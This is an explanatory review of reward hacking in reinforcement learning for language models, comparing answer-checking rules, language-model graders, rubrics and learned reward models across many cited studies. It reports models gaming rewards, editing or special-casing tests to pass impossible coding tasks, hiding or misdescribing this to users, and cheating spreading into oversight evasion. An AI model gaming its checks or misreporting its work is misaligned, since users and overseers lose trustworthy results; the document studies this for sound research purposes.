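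Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same score and so provides no training signal. The proof assumes that a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, as a language model chooses its words. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy are considered, and it applies to both written and learned rewards.

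The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. The researchers call their definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds it too restrictive and argues that reward hacking should mean true reward falling below some threshold. The theorem rules out a guarantee against reward hacking for any rule that leaves something out, but experiments are needed to measure how much Goodharting a particular rule causes.

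### The same questions with a rule and with a grader

The cleanest comparison comes from the study of gradient regularisation by Ackermann and colleagues. A grader's mistake often affects only an unusual kind of response, so the reward jumps when the policy moves slightly towards it. Gradient regularisation subtracts a penalty when a small change in the model's weights would change the reward steeply:

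objective = average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

A larger γ steers training more strongly away from such peaks. The researchers tested this with a learned reward model, a grader and a rule. The table gives results for Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters. The first row shows the percentage of general requests on which GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The other rows show accuracy on the same grade-school maths problems.

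| Reward | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Grader | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

With nothing to restrain the policy, training with the rule nearly doubled its accuracy, while training with the grader almost eliminated it. The grader was given the correct answer and scored responses only for correctness, from 1 to 5. Both rewards therefore had the same aim and the same answer key, so omission can't explain the gap. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the model wrote extra brackets and made-up tags, which the grader rewarded.

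The grader was a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the policies of the same size in the maths rows had one run each. The half-billion-parameter policy had three runs per setting and averaged 52.1% accuracy under the rule and 20.7% under the grader, a smaller gap in the same direction.

The KL penalty recovered much of the lost performance in the grader's run but did not improve the rule's run. This fits the common practice of dropping the penalty when a program checks the answers. Gradient regularisation improved all three runs, including the rule's, so some of its benefit is probably unrelated to faulty rewards.

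Ackermann and colleagues see a kind of hacking under the rule. On harder competition problems, the unregularised policy's score rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of questions between steps 250 and 1,000, and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. They interpret this as the policy concentrating on easy points. But its score fell in every group except the easiest, so the cause may simply have been overfitting or unstable training.

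The method also addresses only errors at narrow peaks in the reward. The researchers say it could even steer a policy towards a broad region where the reward is wrong. A rule that ignores accuracy would be wrong almost everywhere, so there is no reason to expect gradient regularisation to fix that omission.

### DeepSeek's experience with a learned reward

DeepSeek saw over-optimisation in a much larger model. When it trained the model against its learned helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Because of this reward hacking, the company used preference rewards only at the very end of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, partly because of hacking and partly because retraining such a model during a long run takes a lot of compute.

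When DeepSeek prepared the training data for its helpfulness reward model, a language model compared each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order, and DeepSeek discarded pairs whose scores were too close. It also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

This result could be due to a gap in the reward model's training rather than to neural networks being bad at measurement. None of the helpfulness questions were about reasoning, so the reward model was never directly taught what makes a program correct. The company also didn't report a matching run in which a rule replaced the helpfulness reward, and such a run is hard to imagine because no simple rule measures general helpfulness.

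### When the rule is also the test

Rules are harder to apply to agents that operate a computer. To check whether an agent has changed a browser setting or edited a slide correctly, a program has to read the application's internal state. Each application needs its own checking code, which can break when the application changes. The answer key can also go out of date, for example when a task asks who a company's chief executive is and the company appoints a new one.

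Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents with such rules and with three graders, which look at the agent's screenshots and decide whether it has done the task. SeekJudge is their own grader, and the other two are CUAJudge and OS-Themis. During training, the researchers recorded how many attempts passed according to the reward in use and how many passed according to the rule. These are the changes over 75 steps for one model, in percentage points, averaged over three kinds of task:

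| Reward in training | Rise according to that reward | Rise according to the rule | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Five sixths of the apparent progress under CUAJudge was unconfirmed, which strongly suggests that the agent learned to satisfy the grader without doing the tasks. The 2.9 points for OS-Themis look much better, but this grader was strict and passed fewer attempts than the rule throughout. The agent trained with OS-Themis scored 25.6% on new tasks, compared with 30.2% for the agent trained with the rule.

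The zero difference for the rule is not evidence that rules resist hacking, because the researchers compared the rule with itself. The difference would have been zero even if the agent had found a way to exploit the rule.

The rule also makes mistakes, so some of the unconfirmed rise may be real. On a separate set of about 1,000 recorded attempts, the rule disagreed with a strong grader, Codex, in 71 cases. A person reviewed these cases without knowing which verdict came from the rule, and sided with the grader in 48. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks labelled by people, rules accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts, and 16.2% of the attempts they accepted were failures. A policy could therefore exploit errors in these rules, even though a program does the checking.

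Agents trained with SeekJudge also did better on new tasks than agents trained with the rule, even though success was measured by the rule. Across two models and three kinds of task, their success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.15. The agents trained with the rule did better on the training tasks, but there were at most a couple of dozen of these for each kind, so this looks more like overfitting to a few tasks than over-optimisation.

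SeekJudge depended partly on the rule, because the researchers had calibrated its scores on about 1,000 attempts that the rule had labelled. When they repeated one of the six comparisons without that calibration, SeekJudge's lead shrank from 8.4 points to 6.1.

### Correct answers that the rule rejects

Rules should measure best in mathematics, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how well they do there in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training sets, collected responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label whether each final answer agreed with the key. GPT-4o's labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

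They then measured the precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted) of three popular answer matchers. On responses from a strong reasoning model, all three had precision of about 99% or higher.

Recall was worse. The researchers' headline figure is the 86% average for the simplest matcher, which mostly compares strings of text. That matcher therefore rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. The other two matchers can interpret mathematical notation and averaged 92% and 93%. On the hardest of the four sets, recall ranged from 78% to 88%.

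The rejected answers were often correct but written in a different form from the answer key. In one case, the key gave an angle as π/4 and the model wrote 45°. In another, the key used the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote out the equivalent formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

The matcher's recall was lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only these models solve the hardest questions, whose answers tend to be complicated and easy to write in more than one way. If this continues, a matcher that works well today will reject a growing share of correct answers as models improve.

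False negatives are measurement errors, but they do not cause Goodharting in the usual way, because the policy gets no reward for correct answers that the matcher rejects. They do waste training, because GRPO makes those answers less likely whenever other answers to the same question score higher. If half of a policy's answers are correct and the matcher accepts 86% of those, then 7% of all its answers are correct but score 0. The policy may learn to write its answers in the form that the matcher accepts, which is mostly harmless. If the matcher rejects every correct answer to a hard question, the policy learns nothing from that question.

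### Adding a grader to the matcher

Huang and colleagues tried to recover these answers with a hybrid in which the matcher checks every answer first and a grader then checks only the ones the matcher rejects. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98% with the mathematics matcher they used.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the matcher alone and with two kinds of hybrid, one using a grader that the policy did not exploit and the other using a grader that the researchers had fine-tuned to recognise equivalent answers. The first two rows give average scores on six mathematics tests, on which the model averaged 41.0 before training. The third row gives the score on a set of graduate-level science questions, on which it scored 36.4 before training.

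| Training questions | Matcher alone | With unexploited grader | With fine-tuned grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On DeepscaleR, the hybrid gained 2.3 points with about a quarter more training time, and longer training with the matcher alone did not close the gap. The unexploited grader in that row was an ordinary small reasoning model. In the other two rows, it was a grader that other researchers had already trained for the task.

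Of the correct answers that the matcher had rejected, the fine-tuned grader accepted 62%, compared with 49% before fine-tuning. But after about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, the training reward rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best point, before the collapse. On science, the policy ended up worse than before training.

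A hybrid is vulnerable to this trick because the matcher passes every nonsense answer on to the grader. The matcher alone would have given "{" no points. In the runs that used only the matcher, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. This is better evidence that the matcher is reliable than high precision on ordinary answers, because the policy had thousands of chances to find a wrong answer that the matcher would accept.

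The researchers also tested a range of graders with answers designed to fool them. The ordinary model from the successful DeepscaleR run accepted answers made of empty symbols 23.6% of the time, and fine-tuning raised this to 29.5%. They suspect that the policy in that run was too weak to find this flaw in the ordinary model, so a stronger policy might have ruined that run too. Larger graders were usually harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model still accepted 37.8% of wrong answers that came with a persuasive explanation.

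Graders that gave a verdict without writing reasoning first did much better. One, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of bad answers in each of six representative kinds of attack. When the researchers trained a policy with it, the reward never differed from GPT-4o's verdict by more than 0.004. This suggests a developer can recover missed answers without bringing back much Goodharting, though the evidence is one training run with a fairly small policy.

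For short answers with a reliable key, a program removes nearly all the Goodharting that comes from measurement error. In mathematics, however, the matchers rejected about 7% to 14% of a strong model's correct answers, depending on the matcher. In general science, where answers take more varied forms, the three matchers rejected between 42% and 65%. For computer tasks, the program accepts enough failed attempts that a policy might exploit it. None of these figures covers what the rule leaves out, and an exact check doesn't reduce that gap.

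## What goes wrong when a program checks the rule perfectly but the rule misses the aim?

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score points only by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a boat with a high score would also be racing well.

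The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It did not need to finish the race, and it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

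The boat hit every target it got points for, so a more accurate counter would have changed nothing. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed which way of playing was best, because it was not potential-based. If the reward had been based on a potential that measured distance along the course, a lap of the lagoon would have earned nothing, just as the simulated cyclist would have earned nothing by riding in circles.

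OpenAI probably only needed a better rule for the boat race, since a program can easily tell when a boat crosses the finishing line. With language models, however, a program often can't check the part of the aim that the rule leaves out.

### Forbidden words

Developers sometimes need a trained model to stop giving out certain information, for example because European law gives people a right to have personal data erased. Training a new model without the data is usually too expensive, so they train the existing one to behave as if it did not know the information. This is called unlearning, and a list of forbidden words seems like a simple rule for it.

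Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, tried this on Qwen models of four sizes. They chose ten famous people, including Karl Marx, Serena Williams and Vincent van Gogh, and trained models to forget one person at a time. The reward was

F = 1 if the response contains no forbidden term, and 0 otherwise

The researchers wanted the model, when asked about van Gogh, to say something useful about a broader topic without revealing anything about him. But a refusal also scores 1, and so does a response that reveals information about him without using the listed terms. If the list contained "van Gogh" and "Starry Night", a sentence about a Dutch painter who cut off part of his ear would still score 1.

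The trained models did both. A language model that had played no part in the training labelled their responses to new questions. These are the medians across the ten people, and one response can have several labels:

| Model size (parameters) | Useful on a broader topic | Reveals information | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.8% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.7% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
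| 3 billion | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| 7 billion | 95.8% | 50.0% | 18.3% |

The two smallest models learned to refuse almost everything. The largest kept answering, and half of its responses leaked information, down from nearly all before training.

The researchers then added a term against refusing:

reward = F × (0.4 + 0.6 × N)

N is the probability, according to a classifier, that the response is not a refusal. A clear refusal now earns 0.4, while an answer earns 1 if it contains no forbidden words and 0 if it does. In the smallest model, refusal and avoidance fell from 98.3% to 20.0%, but the share of responses that revealed information rose from 2.5% to 57.5%. The earlier refusals had hidden how little the word list covered. Across the four model sizes, models trained with the new term revealed information in 31% to 58% of responses. Some models also learned to produce general text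 about AI policies, which the classifier classified as an answer but the independent labeller labelled as refusal or avoidance.

A third reward worked much better, but it no longer relied on the word list. It gave 0 to refusals and had a grader, GPT-5.4-nano, judge the other responses against a written rubric. A response that revealed information earned 0, one that was still organised around the person earned 0.1, and only a useful answer on a related broader topic earned 1. The models then revealed information in 1% to 3% of responses and were useful on a broader topic in at least 98%. The labeller still marked most responses as refusing or avoiding, but that label also covers changing the subject, which the rubric encourages.

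The better rule also needed the models to be trained first to imitate examples of broad answers. All the percentages above for trained models come from models that had this training, while the text about AI policies came from models that did not. Without it, models learned from the rubric in only eight runs, none of them with the largest model. The largest model almost always wrote about the person, so GRPO had no better response in the group to reinforce.

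A standard unlearning benchmark would have hidden much of this. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the word-list reward lowered the benchmark's measure of remembered facts by 0.32 and a reward for refusing lowered it by 0.26, so both look like successful forgetting. The comparison is limited because there was only one training run for each person and setting, and the labeller saw only each model's most likely answer, so other answers may reveal more.

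### Instructions a program can check

Word counts are about as easy to check as a rule can be. Users often attach such constraints to a request, such as a limit on length or a word the response must contain. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, added one or more constraints to ordinary requests and trained models with this reward:

reward = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

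Each v is 1 if the response meets that constraint and 0 if not, and each w is the number of points that constraint is worth. No term depends on whether the response answers the request.

One request was a maths problem that asked how far a flower shop should cut the price of a pot to make the most profit. The constraints required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model responded with the required words in bold, repeated over and over. A program could have checked the answer to this problem, but the reward did not include that check.

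The researchers tried to fix the reward by adding a learned reward model. A response that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, roughly that model's average, and lost half a point otherwise. With a single constraint worth 1 point, a response that meets it earns 2 if it scores above 7 and 0.5 if it doesn't, while a response that breaks it earns 0 whatever its score.

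The table shows the results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. IFEval tests kinds of constraint that appeared in training, and IFBench tests 58 new ones.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Constraints only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Constraints and learned reward | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

The learned reward restored most of the lost quality on everyday requests but erased about three quarters of the improvement on new constraints. Using it also brings back the kind of reward that developers use verifiers to avoid.

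Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not repeat any word, which nobody could write very well. But the loss is often much larger than the constraint requires. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) describe a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered well, with an average score of 9.33 out of 10 from three language-model judges. When the request also said to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00, though IFBench gives that reply full marks. Among the leading models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to answer the requests less well.

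They explain what the reward leaves out with Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + a constant

The verifier covers only the first term on the right, which is high when the response meets the constraints. The reward leaves out the second term, which is high when the response is a likely reply to the request. To estimate the second term, the researchers gave the request, without the constraints, to the model from before reinforcement learning and measured the average log-probability it assigned to the response's tokens.

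The simplest repair is to add a bonus that grows with this probability. But repetitive text is very predictable, so the policy learned to repeat itself. The researchers' own method, CALIF, therefore rewards a range of probabilities. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The average log-probabilities of these two responses, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the limits for a new response with value ℓ:

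- If ℓ is below ℓ₀, the response gets the ordinary verifier score.
- If ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it gets the verifier score plus 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint.
- If ℓ is above ℓ₁, it gets 0.

For example, suppose ℓ₀ is −2, ℓ₁ is −1, and three responses all meet the only constraint. A list of required words with a value of −6 earns 1 point, a normal answer at −1.5 earns 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.5 earns nothing. If all the responses in a group meet the constraint, the 0.1 bonus can determine the whole update, just as a small format bonus can.

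These are the results for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Constraints met on IFBench | Quality (1–10) | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier and probability bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
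| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

An average log-probability of −1.50 corresponds to about 22% per token, and −5.91 to about 0.3%, so the original model would have assigned very low probability to most of the verifier-trained policy's text. A stronger KL penalty also kept the policy closer to the original model, but when the penalty was strong enough to restore the original quality, the policy met only 23.0% of the constraints, barely more than before training.

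Averaged over five models, training with the verifier alone raised the constraint score from 27.0 to 44.9 but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised the constraint score to 34.6 and kept quality at 4.59. Its constraint gain was less than half as large, though many of the points it missed were worth little. When training with the verifier alone led a model to meet a constraint it had previously failed, the quality of that response fell by 2.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 for CALIF.

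CALIF can also miss the aim because it measures how closely a response resembles the original model's writing. It can reward a fluent wrong answer and give nothing to an excellent one that is too predictable. Yoon and colleagues also tried a bonus from a language-model judge, which usually produced higher quality scores than CALIF, although CALIF did better on most of their other measures. These fixes mostly kept training from making a mediocre score worse, and none of them made the models good at answering constrained requests.

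*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking differently. Code checks the "hard" constraints on length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B checks the "soft" ones, such as style and content. Each check returns 1 only if the response meets all constraints of that type, and the reward is the average of the two, so a response that meets every hard constraint but fails a soft one earns 0.5.

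With this reward, an earlier version of Tülu 3 improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9% to 22.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The AlpacaEval gain looks like the opposite of what Pyatkin and colleagues found, but this model started with much more room to improve. Another model fell from 16.6% to 15.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

The best evidence for splitting the checks between code and a grader comes from training with only one of them. On CFBench, which covers many kinds of constraint, the Tülu model scored 63% before training, 72% after training with both, and 59% after training with code alone. It scored 70% after training with the grader alone judging every constraint. Most of the gain therefore came from the grader, perhaps because 78% of the training constraints were soft.

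This reward still doesn't directly measure whether the response answers the request, though the content constraints presumably cover part of that. It also has the grader's weaknesses. The reward rose more with the grader alone than with code alone, and Peng and colleagues suggest that the grader may have been easier to exploit.

### Tests that contradict the task

For code, the rule is usually a set of tests, and the aim is a program that does what the user described. A model can pass the tests without achieving that aim, and it is often hard to tell from a pass whether it did. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the description. In one task, a function must count the numbers in a range that have a certain property. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A correct program fails this test,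 so any program that passes must violate the description.

The researchers altered two benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software projects. Some tasks had one wrong test, and others had two tests that contradicted each other. The researchers instructed the model not to modify the tests and to stop and explain the problem if it found a flawed one.

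When one test was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of LiveCodeBench tasks. When SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer, or created an object that would compare as equal to any text. One model counted how often the tests had called a function so it could return different answers for the same input.

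If a developer's training data had contained ImpossibleBench's faulty tests, every one of these cheats would have received full reward, and an honest report of the problem would have received none. The benchmark measures finished models, however, so it does not show that training on tests caused the cheating.

Rates in 2026 vary enormously. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, measured 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 easier tasks on the same pattern and ran each model 120 times:

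| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |

Sonnet 5.5 cheated in about a fifth of runs in one study and in none in the other, so these rates depend as much on the tasks and instructions as on the models.

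Some of this behaviour may not really be cheating, because the instructions were ambiguous. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the description, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, so passing the tests could reasonably be taken as the user's priority. When they added a sentence saying that the description took priority and that the model should leave the faulty test failing and report it, cheating stopped in all 280 runs. But the models' reasoning identified the conflict in 97% of the cheating runs, and ambiguity would not explain why, in 34%, the model identified it and then either did not mention it to the user or misdescribed the code.

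The evidence from ordinary tasks is less clear, because someone has to decide which actions count as cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports apparent attempts at reward hacking on 18 of 20 tasks across eight models, but concludes that on one task the flagged behaviour was more likely normal engineering. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

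### Repairing the tests

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating, including clearer instructions, which worked very well on the simpler problems. With contradictory LiveCodeBench tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, though OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. On SWE-bench, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

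Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance. It also stopped Claude Opus 4.1 from editing the tests, its most common way of cheating, but a model could still write code specific to the test inputs.

Another repair let the model submit a message asking for human help, which ended the task. With this option, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original tasks fell slightly. A developer who put this option into a training reward would have to decide how many points it earns. If it earned too many, a policy could ask for help on tasks that were merely hard, and if it earned none, cheating would still score higher.

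These repairs are more encouraging than those for word lists, since some nearly eliminated the behaviour, but they concern cheating on visible tests. Hidden tests, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's code, still check only the cases their writers thought to include. A developer can also subtract points whenever a monitor detects cheating, though that also rewards the policy for evading the monitor.

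### Does cheating on tests spread?

A policy that learns to exploit a coding test might learn only that exploit, or it might learn something more general, such as that the score matters and the instructions do not. Anthropic researchers reported the more general effect in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a model that learned to cheat in real coding environments used for training also began to misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes evidence that learned shortcuts can lead to deception and attempts to evade oversight, and that these can survive later safety training.

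According to the survey, the policy learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, then looks for places where satisfying the evaluator is easier than doing the task. This would explain why cheating spreads, but it is a hypothesis. Evidence that cheating can spread also does not show how often it does in ordinary training, where a policy may find few opportunities to cheat or receive other training that discourages it.

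Ozer and Nti's runs suggest that models that cheat do not always conceal it. Kimi K3 cheated in 69% of its runs, but its report disclosed the conflict at least partly every time. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run and never clearly explained why its code passed. Because Ozer and Nti did not train these models, the difference cannot establish whether cheating causes other misconduct, but it shows that a high cheating rate alone is a poor guide to a model's honesty.

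A developer also cannot rely on a model's own answers to predict whether it will cheat. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 written dilemmas in which it could choose an honest option or a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. It chose the honest option every time but cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs.

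## Can rules graded by a language model cover open-ended answers?

For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, a developer can write a rubric for each prompt and reward the policy when a grader finds that its response meets the criteria. Training with these rewards has improved small models on several tests of open-ended answers. But in the most detailed study so far, it also made answers longer and less accurate, even when the grader applied the rubric well.

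### From a list of criteria to a score

A rubric has criteria for one particular prompt, unlike OpenAI's propositions for refusals, which were the same for every prompt. Experts can write rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. But training requires rubrics for thousands of prompts, so a language model usually writes them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI models turn reference answers into rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric.

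One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too quickly is risky. Here are three of the seven criteria, slightly reworded:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 units over the first four hours | 5 |
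| Explains that a partial correction avoids overcorrecting | 4 |
| Recommends the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 |

The grader reads the question, the response and the rubric, then answers true or false for each criterion and explains why. For a criterion with a negative weight, "true" means that the response has the fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the answers like this, ignoring minus signs when they add up the weights:

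reward = (weights of good features present + weights of faults avoided) / (all weights)

The three weights add up to 10, so:

- A response that recommends 150 units and explains why earns (5 + 4 + 1) / 10 = 1.
- A response that recommends 150 units without an explanation earns (5 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.6.
- A response that recommends 780 units without a warning earns 0.
- A response that only says to ask a doctor earns 0.1, because it avoids the fault.

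A response that recommended 150 units, explained why and then made a false claim about the kidneys would also earn 1.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary answer check is a rubric with a single criterion. Rubrics can also supplement such a check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes some that penalise faulty steps in maths solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss.

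### What rubrics improved, and compared with what

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Their main comparison was with the same grader giving each response a single score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric reward did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

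In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and chose a score from 1 to 10 itself, instead of using a weighted formula. The developer does not have to tune weights, but an auditor cannot see how much each criterion contributed to the score.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the grader had besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
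|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a model-written rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. Removing the criteria about faults made no difference. The researchers suggest that language models have difficulty predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

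This work shows that rubrics can make a grader's scores more useful, but it does not compare them with a learned reward model. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench test, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have done well there too. The gain on GPQA-Diamond does not have this problem, because its questions are multiple choice.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with learned reward models. A large Qwen model used answers from weaker models to list the ways an answer to each request could fail. It turned these into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. The same model then scored pairs of responses on every question. When code could answer a question, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, a program also checked it.

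The response with the higher total became the preferred one in direct preference optimization. The checklist therefore selected training examples and did not reward the policy during reinforcement learning. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Who chose the better response | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 71.4% | 78.1% | 51.3% | 36.2% |
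| Skywork reward model | 69.5% | 82.0% | 55.1% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4% | 83.5% | 50.8% | 38.1% |
| Same judge without a checklist | 70.3% | 76.1% | 51.0% | 33.4% |
| Same judge with four fixed criteria | 72.6% | 80.0% | 52.8% | 38.7% |
| Judge with a checklist | 75.3% | 84.1% | 54.6% | 37.1% |

FollowBench and InFoBench test requests with many explicit requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test more general ones. Judging responses by fixed criteria (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) improved every score in the table, and so did judging them by a checklist. Only the checklist also raised the average score on IFEval, where a program checks the constraints.

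The paper's title overstates these results, because the Skywork reward model did better on both general tests. Checklists helped most with requests that already read like a list of requirements. They were also poor at judging safety, identifying the better response in 71.4% of a standard set of safety comparisons, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

In early experiments, some policies learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. So the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context, and they gave this requirement the maximum weight.

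### When the grader gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's progress on a rubric reflects real improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded another. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with their majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

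Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15% to 21% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new credit was false by this measure. The share rose by about as much when the researchers repeated the run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so larger policies have the problem too.

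The starting figure of 39% is not by itself evidence of hacking. An inconsistent grader will also produce new credits, many of them wrong. The share could also rise because the policy is making less real progress, so that these grading errors make up more of the new credits.

HealthBench scores are better evidence that the policy got worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it was 31.6% at step 450. Training with the weak grader therefore still improved the model, but the training reward kept rising after the improvement had stopped.

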